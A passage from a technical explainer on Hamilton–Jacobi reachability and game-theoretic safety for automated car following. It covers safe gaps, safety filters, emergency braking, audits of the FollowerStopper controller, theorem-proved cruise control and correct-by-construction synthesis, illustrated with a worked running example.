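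The guarantee depends on the assumed bounds on the drivers, 1 m/s² for acceleration and 10° per second for turning rate, but not on predicting what they do within those bounds. The adversarial drivers in the tests accelerated at the limit but didn't exceed it. The value function covered only the next second. In the running example without delay, a one-second horizon would put the boundary of the unsafe set at 1 m instead of 18.75 m.

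If no control satisfies the safety constraint, the filter can relax it, with a large penalty. This keeps the program running but gives up the guarantee. The constraint can be impossible to satisfy even when the car could deal safely with each of the other cars separately, as in the earlier game with one car ahead and one behind. DualShield is also still too slow for real driving. Each round of planning took 0.78 s on average, while the plan's time steps were 0.1 s long. Yang and colleagues expect to speed it up with graphics processors.

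### Drivers with aims of their own

Most drivers want to get somewhere without crashing. A general-sum game can represent this, because each player has their own objective and one player's gain need not be another's loss. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, where, as at a saddle point, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A small example shows why this does not guarantee safety. The automated car chooses a gap of 1.5 m or 33.75 m, and the lead driver chooses to brake gently or hard. The automated car gets a penalty of 1 for the road space lost to the longer gap and 100 for a crash. The lead driver gets a penalty of 1 for the discomfort of braking hard and another 10 for a crash.

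| Costs (automated car, lead driver) | Lead driver brakes gently | Lead driver brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m gap | 0, 0 | 100, 11 |
| 33.75 m gap | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is a 1.5 m gap with gentle braking. The automated car would do worse by dropping back, and the lead driver would do worse by braking hard. But if a deer runs out and the driver brakes hard anyway, the cars crash. Under a worst-case analysis, the automated car would choose the longer gap, where its loss is never more than 1.

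In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium protects the automated car if the lead car departs from its equilibrium strategy. The departure can't lower the lead car's cost, and because the two costs are opposites, it can't raise the automated car's cost. In the table, the costs aren't opposites, and the lead driver's mistake raises both.

*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, by Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, makes the equilibrium more cautious. The automated car plans as if other drivers will be hostile for a short time and then cooperative. The hostile phase represents a moment of distraction, during which the other drivers lower their costs by getting closer to the automated car. After that phase, coming too close raises their costs.

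In one simulation, two cars approach each other on a two-lane road. The automated car stays close to its lane when there is no hostile phase, but with a five-second hostile phase it swerves outwards enough to delay any collision until after the other driver is cooperative again. The program solved each version in under half a second.

In the running example, a one-second hostile phase would mean the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. The automated car would need a gap of 5.3 m, or 13.3 m if the phase lasted two seconds. If it kept the 5.3 m gap and the lead car braked until it stopped, it would hit the lead car at about 5.8 m/s.

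Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest hostile phase that changes the automated car's plan only slightly. This is convenient, but it bases the level of caution on the effect on the plan rather than on how long drivers are distracted. Their program also finds only a local equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy slightly. The automated car must keep its distance from the path the program computes for the other driver, but the real driver may take a different one. The method therefore offers no formal guarantee, although the car can recompute its plan as the situation changes.

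### Trucks that influence a driver

In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues study a human driver who may cut in between four automated trucks, which are meant to travel 9 m apart at 30 m/s. The truck just behind the car plays a Stackelberg game with the driver, in which the truck commits to an action first and the driver responds. The truck can therefore take into account how its driving will affect the driver.

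The truck plans 5.5 s ahead. To keep the calculation manageable, Stefansson and colleagues use a detailed model for the first 0.5 s and a coarse one for the next 5 s. In the coarse model, the driver is only partly rational. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's expected payoff to the driver and λ sets how consistently the driver picks the action with the highest Q. The truck minimises the average harm over these actions, so a rare but disastrous action may have little influence on its plan.

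In a driving simulator, a person overtook the platoon using keyboard controls. In one scenario, another car approached head-on in the same lane, so the driver had to merge between the trucks. The truck predicted this, braked early and opened a gap. A version that predicted only 0.5 s ahead didn't brake until the car was already moving over, and in one run it almost hit the car. In another scenario, the driver was approaching an exit and had no urgent need to merge. The truck with the longer horizon then closed its gap slightly to discourage the car from cutting in.

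These are case studies without formal guarantees, and the outcome depends on the objective functions the designer chooses. Stefansson and colleagues had to give the truck a large penalty for a head-on crash between the two cars. Without it, the truck might close the gap to keep one car out, even with the other coming towards that car.

### Drivers who react, and predictions that fail

A model learned from ordinary traffic may be wrong if people drive differently around automated cars. A driver with a car 1.5 m behind might speed up, change lanes or tap the brakes as a warning. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of cars following that closely, so they would be little help in predicting the driver's response. Drivers may also learn that automated cars always give way and start cutting in at shorter distances.

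The experiments provide little evidence about this. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, the other car never reacted. Stefansson and colleagues recorded the human driver with one truck controller and replayed the drive with a second, so the driver couldn't respond to the second controller. They did find similar behaviour when they made the recording with the second controller instead. DualShield's cooperative drivers reacted to the automated car, but their reactions were programmed using the Intelligent Driver Model.

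The automated car's reaction to a prediction can also make that prediction out of date. If the car brakes because its program predicts that another driver will merge, that driver may see a larger gap and merge sooner, or may decide to wait. The program then has to predict again, and a guarantee based on the first prediction doesn't apply to the new one.

Some methods have a fallback for when the model fails. Li and colleagues' method falls back on the car's physical limits. If Yang and colleagues' planner can't find a solution, it can reuse the rest of its last collision-free plan or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop.

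A fallback to the worst-case controller can come too late. In the running example, an automated car 1.5 m behind the lead car already brakes fully as soon as its half-second delay allows. Switching controllers at that point therefore changes nothing, and the automated car still hits the lead car at 4.2 m/s.

With an earlier warning, the automated car could avoid a collision. Its brakes would have to take full effect about 0.6 s before the lead car started to brake at 8 m/s², or it would have to start slowing at 2 m/s² about 2.2 s beforehand and then brake fully after its usual delay. A good prediction might provide this warning, for instance based on a queue detected ahead of the lead car, but a fallback has to work when the prediction is wrong. The designer therefore has to keep the automated car inside the worst-case safe set at all times and use the driver model only to choose among the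 actions that keep it there. In the running example, that means keeping the full 33.75 m.

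## Running the safe set in a moving car

A safety filter is a program that keeps the automated car inside the safe set while an ordinary controller drives. It checks every acceleration the controller outputs and changes it only near the edge of the set. The controller therefore does not need to be proved safe, and it can rely on predictions about other drivers.

### From a stored function to a control rule

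Engineers usually solve the game in advance and store the value function V in the car as a table. In each control cycle, the filter looks up V and its slopes at the measured gap and speeds, interpolating between grid points. The basic car-following game needs no table, because the stopping-distance formula gives V directly.

The simplest filter lets the proposed acceleration through while V is above zero. Once V reaches zero, the filter substitutes the optimal safe input, which in car following is full braking. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that optimal safe inputs tend to be extreme, so sudden switches between them and normal driving make the car's motion jittery.

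A smoother filter, of the kind DualShield uses, limits how fast V may fall:

dV/dt ≥ −γV

This must hold for every acceleration within the lead car's bounds. The constant γ, measured per second, sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. When V is large, the rule allows almost any input. As V shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, so V can approach zero but never cross it. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) uses an inequality of this kind for a truck that follows another vehicle. In the paper's general version, any continuous, increasing function that is zero at zero can replace γV. The filter applies the permitted input closest to the ordinary controller's output.

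For the running example without delay, the inequality becomes a simple limit on acceleration. If the lead car brakes fully, V changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b_A), where u is the automated car's acceleration and b_A its hardest braking. The filter therefore requires

u ≤ −b_A(1 − γV/v)

At 30 m/s with γ = 3 per second, the car may hold its speed if V is 10 m, must brake at 3 m/s² or harder if V is 5 m, and must brake fully if V is zero.

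The car can hold a steady speed only if V is at least v/γ, which adds 1/γ seconds to its time headway. At 30 m/s, this extra gap is 10 m with γ = 3 and 30 m with γ = 1. A larger γ lets the car follow more closely but makes its braking more abrupt, and a very large γ gives almost the same behaviour as the simple filter.

### One braking event

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 50 m apart, and the automated car's brakes take effect half a second after the filter's command. To allow for this delay, the filter looks up V for the predicted state half a second ahead, assuming the lead car brakes fully until then. The safe gap is 33.75 m, so V starts at 16.25 m.

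With the simple filter, a full stop by the lead car goes as follows:

1. At 0 s, the lead car starts to brake at 8 m/s². The automated car holds its speed, and V falls by 30 m every second.
2. At 0.54 s, V reaches zero and the filter orders full braking. The gap is still 48.8 m, and the lead car is only 4.3 m/s slower.
3. At 1.04 s, the automated car's brakes take effect. The gap is 45.7 m, and the lead car has slowed to 21.7 m/s.
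4. At 3.75 s, the lead car stops. The automated car is 15.8 m behind it, travelling at 13.75 m/s.
5. At 6.04 s, the automated car stops with the bumpers just touching.

The smoother filter with γ = 3 acts earlier. It first commands gentle braking at 0.21 s, when V has fallen to 10 m. The car starts to decelerate at 0.71 s, and its deceleration reaches about 4.6 m/s² half a second later and 5.7 m/s² half a second after that. Passengers feel the braking build up over about a second instead of all at once.

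The smoother filter lets V shrink almost to zero, so it also leaves almost no gap at the end unless the designer has defined failure as a gap below some minimum.

### Safety, then comfort, then efficiency

In their PATH work, Lygeros and colleagues designed the controller around three ranked objectives. The first is safety, meaning no collision. The second is comfort, meaning jerk within 2.5 m/s³. The third is efficiency, meaning settling quickly at a target speed and spacing. They posed a game for each objective in turn, and each later game allowed only inputs that met the earlier requirements.

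The resulting controller puts safety ahead of comfort, and comfort ahead of efficiency. Inside the safe set, it uses the efficient controller's jerk, limited to 2.5 m/s³ in either direction. At the edge of the set or outside it, the controller brakes as hard and as quickly as the car can.

The target spacing is the distance the car travels in one second plus 10 m, or 40 m at 30 m/s. In the running example, that is 6.25 m more than the safe gap. If the lead car brakes fully, this margin lasts about 0.2 s, and in that time the comfort limit lets the following car's braking reach only about 0.5 m/s². The ranking determines which objective is relaxed first, but the car still changes abruptly from a comfortable ride to an emergency stop.

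### A gradual emergency manoeuvre

In *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff use an emergency manoeuvre that starts gently. Their ordinary controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. The controller assumes the lead car will keep its speed, which suits a comfortable ride but doesn't guarantee safety.

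Every tenth of a second, the program checks whether the car could take the planned step and still stop in time if the lead car braked fully. If so, the car takes the step; otherwise, it starts the emergency manoeuvre, whose acceleration after t seconds is 1 − cᵗ until it reaches full braking. The constant c is greater than 1 and sets how quickly the braking builds up. The ordinary controller takes over again as soon as one of its planned steps passes the check. Since the lead car rarely brakes fully, this usually happens while the braking is still mild.

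Starting to brake gently requires a longer gap. If the automated car in the running example took one second to reach 6 m/s² in this way, it would need about 94.4 m to stop instead of 75 m. The safe gap with delay would rise from 33.75 m to 53.1 m.

Magdici and Althoff simulated the controller following more than 300 vehicles recorded on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and added sudden braking to make the test harder. The table compares the gradual manoeuvre with one that brakes fully from the start.

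| Emergency manoeuvre | Average gap | Average gap beyond the safe distance | Standard deviation of jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 22.1 m | 3.4 m | 0.88 m/s³ |
| Gradual, then full | 23.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.30 m/s³ |

The gradual version cut the variation in jerk by two thirds and lengthened the average gap by only 1.7 m. The increase was small partly because the car that braked abruptly kept dropping back further than it needed to. Traffic was also slow, averaging 10.7 m/s, and the gradual version needs much more extra room at 30 m/s.

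In a line of three automated cars behind a recorded one, the emergency manoeuvre was active 8.6–10.1% of the time. That is a large share for an emergency manoeuvre, but most of these interventions would have felt like ordinary braking. The calculation took 0.08 s on average on a laptop-class processor, which leaves little spare time in a 0.1 s cycle.

### A reachability constraint inside the trajectory optimiser

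In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) studied two cars that start side by side and have to swap lanes. A planner predicts the human driver's behaviour and chooses a new trajectory about three times a second. A second program follows that trajectory by solving a small optimisation problem 100 times a second, which balances tracking error against abrupt steering and braking.

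The safety rule adds a constraint to this problem. When V falls to 0.05 m or less, the optimiser may use only inputs that keep V from falling further, whatever the other driver does. Many combinations of steering and braking can satisfy this, so the car can choose the one that changes its plan least. In single-lane following, the car would have to brake fully, because V already assumes full braking and anything gentler lets V fall if the lead car brakes fully.

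The relative motion has seven state variables. Computing V took about 70 hours, even on a coarse grid of roughly ten million points, but the car only has to look up the stored result.

Leung and colleagues tested the method on X1, a full-size experimental car, at about 8 m/s. The opponent was a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick, sometimes straight into X1's path. They compared three controllers:

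- one that followed the trajectory and had no reachability rule
- one that switched to the optimal avoidance input near the unsafe set
- the new one, with the constraint inside the optimiser

The switching controller scored highest on safety, measured by V, but it braked heavily and swerved well outside the lane. The new controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and nearly as smooth as the one without a reachability rule. In further trials at 4 m/s, X1 used its own laser sensors to track a tenth-scale radio-controlled car and moved gently out of its way.

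V nevertheless dipped below zero with all three controllers. In one run it fell from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. The calculation of V assumed that X1 could steer to any angle instantly, but turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds, so the formal guarantee didn't hold for the real car. Raising the threshold above 0.5 m to make the controllers act earlier would have prevented the lane swap even with a careful human driver. Leung and colleagues suggest adding the steering angle to the state, though this would make the computation far larger.

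Alan and colleagues had a similar problem with the brakes of a heavy truck. Their first filter worked in simulation, but the real truck violated the safety limit when the vehicle ahead braked hard, because the model left out how the truck's braking system behaves. They measured the error and redesigned the filter to brake earlier and harder, and the truck then kept a safe distance. The theory behind the redesign guarantees that the truck stays within a slightly enlarged set, and how much larger the set is depends on how large the braking errors can be.

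### What goes wrong, and how to fix it

If the ordinary controller keeps closing the gap, the simple filter makes the brakes pulse. Suppose the lead car in the running example holds its speed, there is no delay, and the ordinary controller accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever it can. When V reaches zero, the filter brakes fully for one 0.1 s cycle, which raises V by about 3 m. The ordinary controller then accelerates and uses up those 3 m in about 0.3 s. The car's acceleration therefore switches between +2 and −6 m/s² two or three times a second. The smoother filter avoids this because the car settles where the limit on its acceleration is zero. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) describes another remedy, blending the ordinary and safe inputs gradually instead of switching between them.

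Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A hybrid controller for safe and efficient collision avoidance control*, also warn that switching controllers can cause uncomfortable changes in acceleration. Their design chooses between two target speeds and keeps the car slow enough to stop within the gap, even if the lead car stopped instantly. But their simulations assume emergency braking of 12 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 30 m/s in 37.5 m, half the distance the automated car in the running example needs.

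A filter that checks V only at the start of each cycle can miss the moment when V reaches zero. If V is just above zero at 30 m/s and the lead car starts to brake fully, V can fall to −3 m within 0.1 s, or to −4 m if the automated car is accelerating at 2 m/s². V then dips briefly below zero even though both cars stayed within their bounds. Checking 100 times a second makes this dip a tenth as deep, whereas a dip caused by a wrong model would remain. The filter can avoid the problem by checking where the car could be at the end of the cycle if the lead car brakes fully in the meantime. Leung and colleagues applied their constraint to the next three steps, or 30 ms, to allow for approximations in the optimiser.

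**Needless braking.** The filter may intervene when the other driver is doing nothing dangerous. X1 sometimes swerved when the other car stayed in its lane, slightly off-centre. The model let that car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do, so more realistic limits on its steering would help. In car following, a low γ can also cause needless braking. With the half-second delay, the running example needs a gap of 63.75 m to hold a steady speed if γ = 1, but only 43.75 m if γ = 3. Raising γ is safer than assuming the lead car brakes more gently, because it preserves the worst-case guarantee.

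When a close cut-in puts the car outside the safe set, there may be no available input that satisfies the filter's inequality. If V is −5 m at 30 m/s and γ is 3, the inequality requires braking at 9 m/s², but the car can manage only 6 m/s². An optimiser without a fallback then returns no solution. The PATH controller keeps braking as hard as it can, which is still its best strategy. Leung and colleagues let the optimiser violate the constraint with a large penalty, so it always returns an input. They also propose scoring collisions by severity, for instance by kinetic energy, so that a car that can't avoid a crash would crash at a lower speed.

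**Accounting for the filter in planning.** A planner that does not account for the safety filter may keep commanding a manoeuvre the filter has just prevented. In one simulation by Leung and colleagues, the safety constraint made the car swerve right, completely off the road. The planner's goal was still to reach the left lane before the road ended, so the car steered back sharply, overshot and left the road on the other side. Adding the road edges to the optimisation problem fixed this, because the optimiser could then plan a smooth return. A second reachability constraint for the edge worked less well because it took effect only at the last moment, and the car braked almost to a stop. In car following, the planner should choose a target gap at which the filter does not intervene, such as 43.75 m or more with γ = 3.

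### Filters that adapt to the road

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to represent V for many sets of road conditions, instead of solving the game separately for each. Its inputs include the car's state, the friction coefficient, the shape of the road edges and the strength of the disturbances. The filter's task is to keep the car between the edges of a track with no other traffic.

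In each cycle, the filter tries 129 possible inputs and predicts the state a short time Δt later for each. It keeps those that satisfy

V(next state) ≥ the larger of (1 − γΔt)·V(current state) and 0

and applies the one closest to the driver's command. This is the smoother rule written for a controller that acts in steps. If no input qualifies, a recovery controller that the researchers trained alongside the network takes over.

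In simulation, the car stayed on the track in every trial when the filter knew the true friction coefficient, including on tracks not used in training. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the track in 40–43% of trials. When it was 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials if the filter assumed 0.92 and in 17% if it assumed 0.52. Underestimating grip was also dangerous because the resulting commands could take the car off the track. In single-lane following, underestimating the automated car's own braking ability only makes the gap longer than necessary.

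Sahin and colleagues then asked a professional driver to try to drive a full-size car off the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed between the track's edges in every session. All of these tests took place on dry pavement, and the largest friction error was 0.12.

The method loses the formal guarantee because nobody has proved a bound on the network's error, so Sahin and colleagues call the learned function an "uncertified certificate". The basic car-following game wouldn't need a network to adapt to grip, because the formula for the safe gap already includes both cars' braking limits.

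### Reachability as a training signal

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses the value function only while training a controller. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Here the program learns to steer round a stationary obstacle on a slippery road, and it incurs a cost whenever V indicates that the car has entered the unsafe set. Training aims to maximise the reward while keeping the average total cost below a limit.

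The researchers learned V from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers. They then trained the controller in simulation and tested it with ten random seeds. The controller avoided the obstacle and returned safely to its lane every time. A version whose cost reflected only the current danger also avoided every collision but completed the manoeuvre in only 70% of runs.

On a real car at about 15 m/s, the controller steered more gently than a planner based on predictive control. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the planner, and its peak turn rate was less than half the planner's. The comparison covers only one scenario, with a stationary obstacle.

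This method doesn't keep the formal guarantee either. The limit applies to an average cost, so a controller can meet it and still enter the unsafe set on some drives. The definition of V includes a worst-case disturbance, but the training formula uses only what happened next in the recorded runs. Nothing checks the steering commands against V once the car is on the road. A designer could restore a guarantee by running the trained controller under a verified filter, whose proof wouldn't depend on how well the training went.

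## Auditing a controller that already exists

Many cars already have a following controller, and whoever approves one needs to know whether it keeps the car in the safe set. They can also use the game to check this, with one change.

### Only the lead car plays

An existing controller is a fixed rule that turns the measured gap and speeds into an acceleration. The automated car no longer chooses, so the auditor replaces u in the equations of motion with the controller's own formula, f(x, r, v). The Hamiltonian loses its maximum:

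H = (∂V/∂x)·r + min over d of (∂V/∂r)·d + (∂V/∂v − ∂V/∂r)·f(x, r, v)

The solver otherwise works as before, and V is now the smallest gap that the lead car can cause against this particular controller.

No controller can do better than best play, so its safe set lies inside the safe set of the full game. If a state is in the game's safe set but not in the controller's, a crash from that state is due to the controller, because another response would have avoided it. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) draws a similar distinction between proving that a safe input exists and proving that a concrete cruise controller stays safe.

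The lead car's most harmful strategy can also depend on how the follower responds. Against a follower that responds as well as it can, the most harmful strategy is to brake fully at once. Against a fixed controller, the lead car may do more harm by speeding up before it brakes, if the controller follows it to a speed at which the gap is too short. Testing a controller against immediate full braking can therefore show that it is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

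### FollowerStopper's four zones

FollowerStopper is a controller designed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested it on a circular track 260 m in circumference, where it controlled the speed of one of the 21 cars. When people drove all the cars, waves of braking formed without any outside cause. With FollowerStopper set to 7.5 m/s, the variation in speed fell by 81% and fuel consumption by more than 40%.

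The controller holds a desired speed and slows down only when the gap requires it. It compares the gap with three boundaries, each given by

ω + w²/(2α)

where w is the closing speed, or zero if the lead car is faster. For the three boundaries, ω is 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m, and α is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². They separate four zones:

1. Below the first boundary, the controller commands a speed of zero.
2. Between the first and second, the commanded speed rises from zero to the lead car's speed.
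3. Between the second and third, it rises from the lead car's speed to the desired speed.
4. Beyond the third, the controller commands the desired speed.

Behind a slower lead car, the automated car settles at the second boundary, where the commanded speed equals the lead car's speed. The closing speed there is zero, so the gap is 5.25 m at any speed. That is a headway of 0.7 s at 7.5 m/s but less than 0.2 s at 30 m/s.

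With the brakes and half-second delay of the running example, a gap of 5.25 m is enough at speeds up to 7.9 m/s. The track tests used speed settings from 6.5 to 8 m/s, so the gap was roughly suitable. But half a second isn't a generous allowance, because the test car's brake controller had a rise time of about 0.8 s when Stern and colleagues commanded it to slow by 1 m/s.

### A pass, a failure and a redesign

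In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, Chou, Gibson and colleagues examined whether the controller would also be safe at highway speeds. They set the desired speed to 30 m/s and modelled the car's response as a lag:

dv/dt = (commanded speed − v)/τ

With this formula, the car makes up about 63% of a difference in speed in τ seconds. They also collected data from more than 180 drives by one driver, covering over 1,100 miles at speeds up to 30 m/s, and used it to estimate the acceleration bounds and later to evaluate the computed safe set.

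FollowerStopper passed when failure was defined as contact, because it had a safe set that contained every state recorded on the drives. Chou and colleagues then simulated the controller behind lead cars from the recordings. It never collided, but in the low-speed simulation it followed at about 5 m, while the human driver left more room as speed rose. Its gap was still short at high speed, which they considered undesirable because it left little time to respond to unexpected events.

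They therefore changed the failure criterion to a headway below 0.4 s, and FollowerStopper failed. One can predict this by hand, because a 5.25 m gap gives a headway below 0.4 s at any speed above about 13 m/s.

The redesigned controller adds the automated car's speed multiplied by a headway (0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 s) to each boundary. If the ω values are unchanged, the car settles 5.25 + 1.2 × 30 = 41.25 m behind a lead car travelling at 30 m/s. The new controller met the headway criterion, and its safe set again contained all the recorded states. Chou and colleagues concluded that the new controller was "theoretically as safe as a human driver".

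### What the first pass must have assumed

The paper gives no numbers for the acceleration bounds, the lag or the horizon, but the hand solution rules out some values. For different gaps at 30 m/s, the table gives the hardest lead-car braking at which the automated car can still avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s². The table assumes the best possible response, so a real controller may do worse.

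| Gap at 30 m/s | Lead braking covered, no delay | Lead braking covered, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 m (original controller) | 6.5 m/s² | 5.25 m/s² |
| 12 m (headway of 0.4 s) | 7.1 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² |
| 33.75 m (running example) | 10.9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| 41.25 m (redesigned controller) | 13.3 m/s² | 9.2 m/s² |

With the bounds of the running example, the original controller would be unsafe at almost any starting speed. The lead driver could speed up to 29 m/s, wait until the automated car was following about 5 m behind, and then brake at 8 m/s². The cars would collide at a relative speed of about 5.7 m/s. The study found a safe set, so it must have either given the lead car weaker brakes relative to the follower, used a time horizon too short to include this manoeuvre, or let the automated car brake unrealistically hard.

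The last possibility comes from the lag formula. If τ is 0.5 s and the controller commands a stop from 30 m/s, the formula gives an initial deceleration of 60 m/s². Chou and colleagues also state limits on the automated car's acceleration, which would prevent this if the solver kept the formula's output within those limits. An auditor would want to check the code to see whether it does.

In *Safety and Stability Analysis of FollowerStopper*, Fishbein and Kreienkamp had also proved the controller safe for a single lane with no merging. They capped the car's speed according to its maximum deceleration and a sensor range of 81 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that range from about 31 m/s, but this does not prove that it can safely drive 5 m behind another car at that speed.

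### Why 12 m and 33.75 m differ

At 30 m/s, a headway of 0.4 s is a gap of 12 m, about a third of the 33.75 m safe gap in the running example. Chou and colleagues chose this threshold from their data, whereas the safe gap is calculated from the half-second delay and the automated car's weaker brakes.

A 12 m gap would be just enough to prevent a collision if both cars could brake equally hard and the delay were 0.4 s. In the running example, however, an automated car 12 m behind would hit the lead car at about 7.7 m/s.

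The redesigned controller normally follows at 41.25 m, not 12 m. This gap is 7.5 m longer than the running example requires, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the braking command to build up. The redesign is therefore an improvement, and probably a larger one than the 0.4 s criterion suggests.

### Why covering the data doesn't show parity with people

The acceleration bounds come from too little driving to be worst-case bounds. The recordings include many lead cars, but only the ones that a single driver followed. If the 180 drives are independent samples of the same kind of driving, there is an even chance that the next 180, or about three months at two drives a day, will include harder braking than any recorded so far.

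Using the same recordings to set the bounds and evaluate the result also weakens the evaluation. The 0.4 s threshold was the shortest headway in the data, so no recorded state could violate it. The check could still have failed, because the closing speeds could have put some states outside the safe set, but another driver's data would have made it more convincing.

Even with perfect bounds, the conclusion about human drivers wouldn't follow. If a safe set contains the recorded states, the controller could take over in any of them and avoid a failure, as long as the lead car stayed within the bounds. That doesn't show how often the controller would get into worse states by itself. The original FollowerStopper's safe set also contained every recorded state under the distance criterion, so the same argument would imply that it was as safe as a human driver, yet Chou and colleagues judged it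 not safe enough to deploy.

Parity with human drivers would mean an equal crash rate, and 1,100 miles is too short a distance to establish that. In the Waymo comparison, human drivers struck the vehicle ahead about once every 2.3 million miles, roughly 2,000 times the distance in this data set.

### When the code differs from the equations

An analysis of a controller's equations applies to the car only if the car's software implements those equations. *Followerstopper Revisited* (Bhadani, 2025) includes code for the original controller that ends with a rule missing from the equations. Whenever the gap exceeds 16 m, the code commands the reference speed, regardless of the closing speed.

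The rule makes no difference at closing speeds below about 3.2 m/s, because the third boundary is then under 16 m. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car starts to slow at 106 m under the equations and is commanded to stop at about 38 m, but the code does nothing until 16 m. If the automated car approached a lead car travelling at a steady speed 12 m/s lower than its own, it would hit the lead car at about 4.9 m/s, given the brakes and delay of the running example.

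At 30 m/s, the same line would override the redesign. Even the innermost of the new boundaries is at 16.5 m, so the car would be commanded to go at full speed at every gap where the redesign was meant to slow it gently. The redesigned car kept long gaps in simulation, so the simulated controller evidently didn't include the line. But if an engineer updated the boundaries in the old code and overlooked its last few lines, the safety analysis wouldn't apply to the resulting car.

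Monitoring can detect mismatches of this kind. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved properties of a simplified model of the path-following controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, then recorded the real software's signals in simulation and checked whether they satisfied the conditions of the proof. The software came within 0.2–0.4 m of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. The study didn't involve a lead car, but in the running example, driving 0.8 m/s too fast at 30 m/s would add about 4.5 m to the safe gap.

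### Proving a whole class of controllers safe

A theorem prover can establish safety without a grid, and for many controllers at once. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a car is safe if its controller obeys a simple rule. The car may always brake, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may choose any other acceleration only if the gap exceeds

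v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2B) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv)

where b is the least braking that every car can achieve, B is the greatest, A is the greatest acceleration, and ε is the longest time between control updates. With b = 6 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 0 and ε = 0.5 s, the formula gives 33.75 m at 30 m/s. With A = 2 m/s², it gives 39.1 m, the same as the RSS formula.

The proof allows the lead car to change its acceleration at every update to any value between −B and A, whereas the proof by Rizaldi and colleagues covered only full braking. An auditor can use the theorem by checking whether an existing controller obeys the rule. The original FollowerStopper doesn't obey it with these values, because it holds a steady speed while 5.25 m behind a car travelling at 30 m/s.

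Loos and colleagues extended the proof from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, and then to a highway with any number of lanes. They treat a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another. A car may appear only where it is a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind.

The two-car theorem allows the lead car to do anything physically possible, so it could apply in ordinary traffic. The highway theorem assumes that every car follows the rule, including when it changes lanes. Both assume accurate information about the car ahead at least every ε seconds and brakes that respond instantly to a command. If the brakes take another 0.2 s to act, a car at 30 m/s travels an extra 6 m that isn't included in the proof. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors and curved lanes for later work.

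### Building the controller from its specification

Another approach generates the control law from the safety requirements instead of auditing an existing one. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, in *Preliminary Results on Correct-by-Construction Control Software Synthesis for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014), wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must always be true and what must eventually become true. The headway must always be at least 1 s, and the wheel force must stay between braking at 0.3 g and accelerating at 0.2 g. If a lead car stays in range, the automated car must eventually reach and keep a chosen headway without exceeding a chosen speed.

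The synthesis program works backwards to find states from which some permitted force can meet all the requirements, then builds a controller that chooses such a force. Nilsson and colleagues did this in two ways. Calculating with regions bounded by straight lines took a few hundredths of a second, while dividing the states and inputs into a finite grid took 56 s. The resulting controllers work from similar sets of starting states.

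The proof assumes that the lead car travels at a known, constant 12 m/s and that a new lead car appears only in a state from which the controller can meet its requirements. At the 1 s minimum, an automated car travelling at the same speed is 12 m behind. If the lead car then braked at 8 m/s², the automated car, braking at 0.3 g, would need a gap of about 15.5 m to avoid a collision, even with no delay. The guarantee does not cover this case, which the worst-case game was designed to handle.

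A follow-up, *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, 2016), lets the lead car's speed vary within stated speed and acceleration limits. It also uses the generated software to supervise an existing cruise controller, much like a safety filter. An auditor can then focus on whether the model fits the car and whether the specification captures what people want, though someone must still check that the supervisor runs correctly in the car.

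### An audit procedure

An auditor can find many of the problems above with a calculator, before running a solver.

1. List the assumptions. Write down both cars' bounds, the delay, the permitted starting states, the failure criterion and the horizon, with a number and a source for each. A missing number is a finding in itself, because nobody can reproduce the safe set without it. Then compare the equations with the code that runs in the car.

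2. Recompute one point by hand. Two cars at equal speeds, at the highest speed the guarantee covers, make a good test. Multiplying speed by delay was enough to cast doubt on the 2 m gap for Scania trucks.

3. Vary each bound separately. A cruise-control test in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of neural controllers, has a lead car that brakes at a fixed 2 m/s². In the running example, that would reduce the safe gap from 33.75 m to less than 0.4 m, so passing such a test says almost nothing about a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s².

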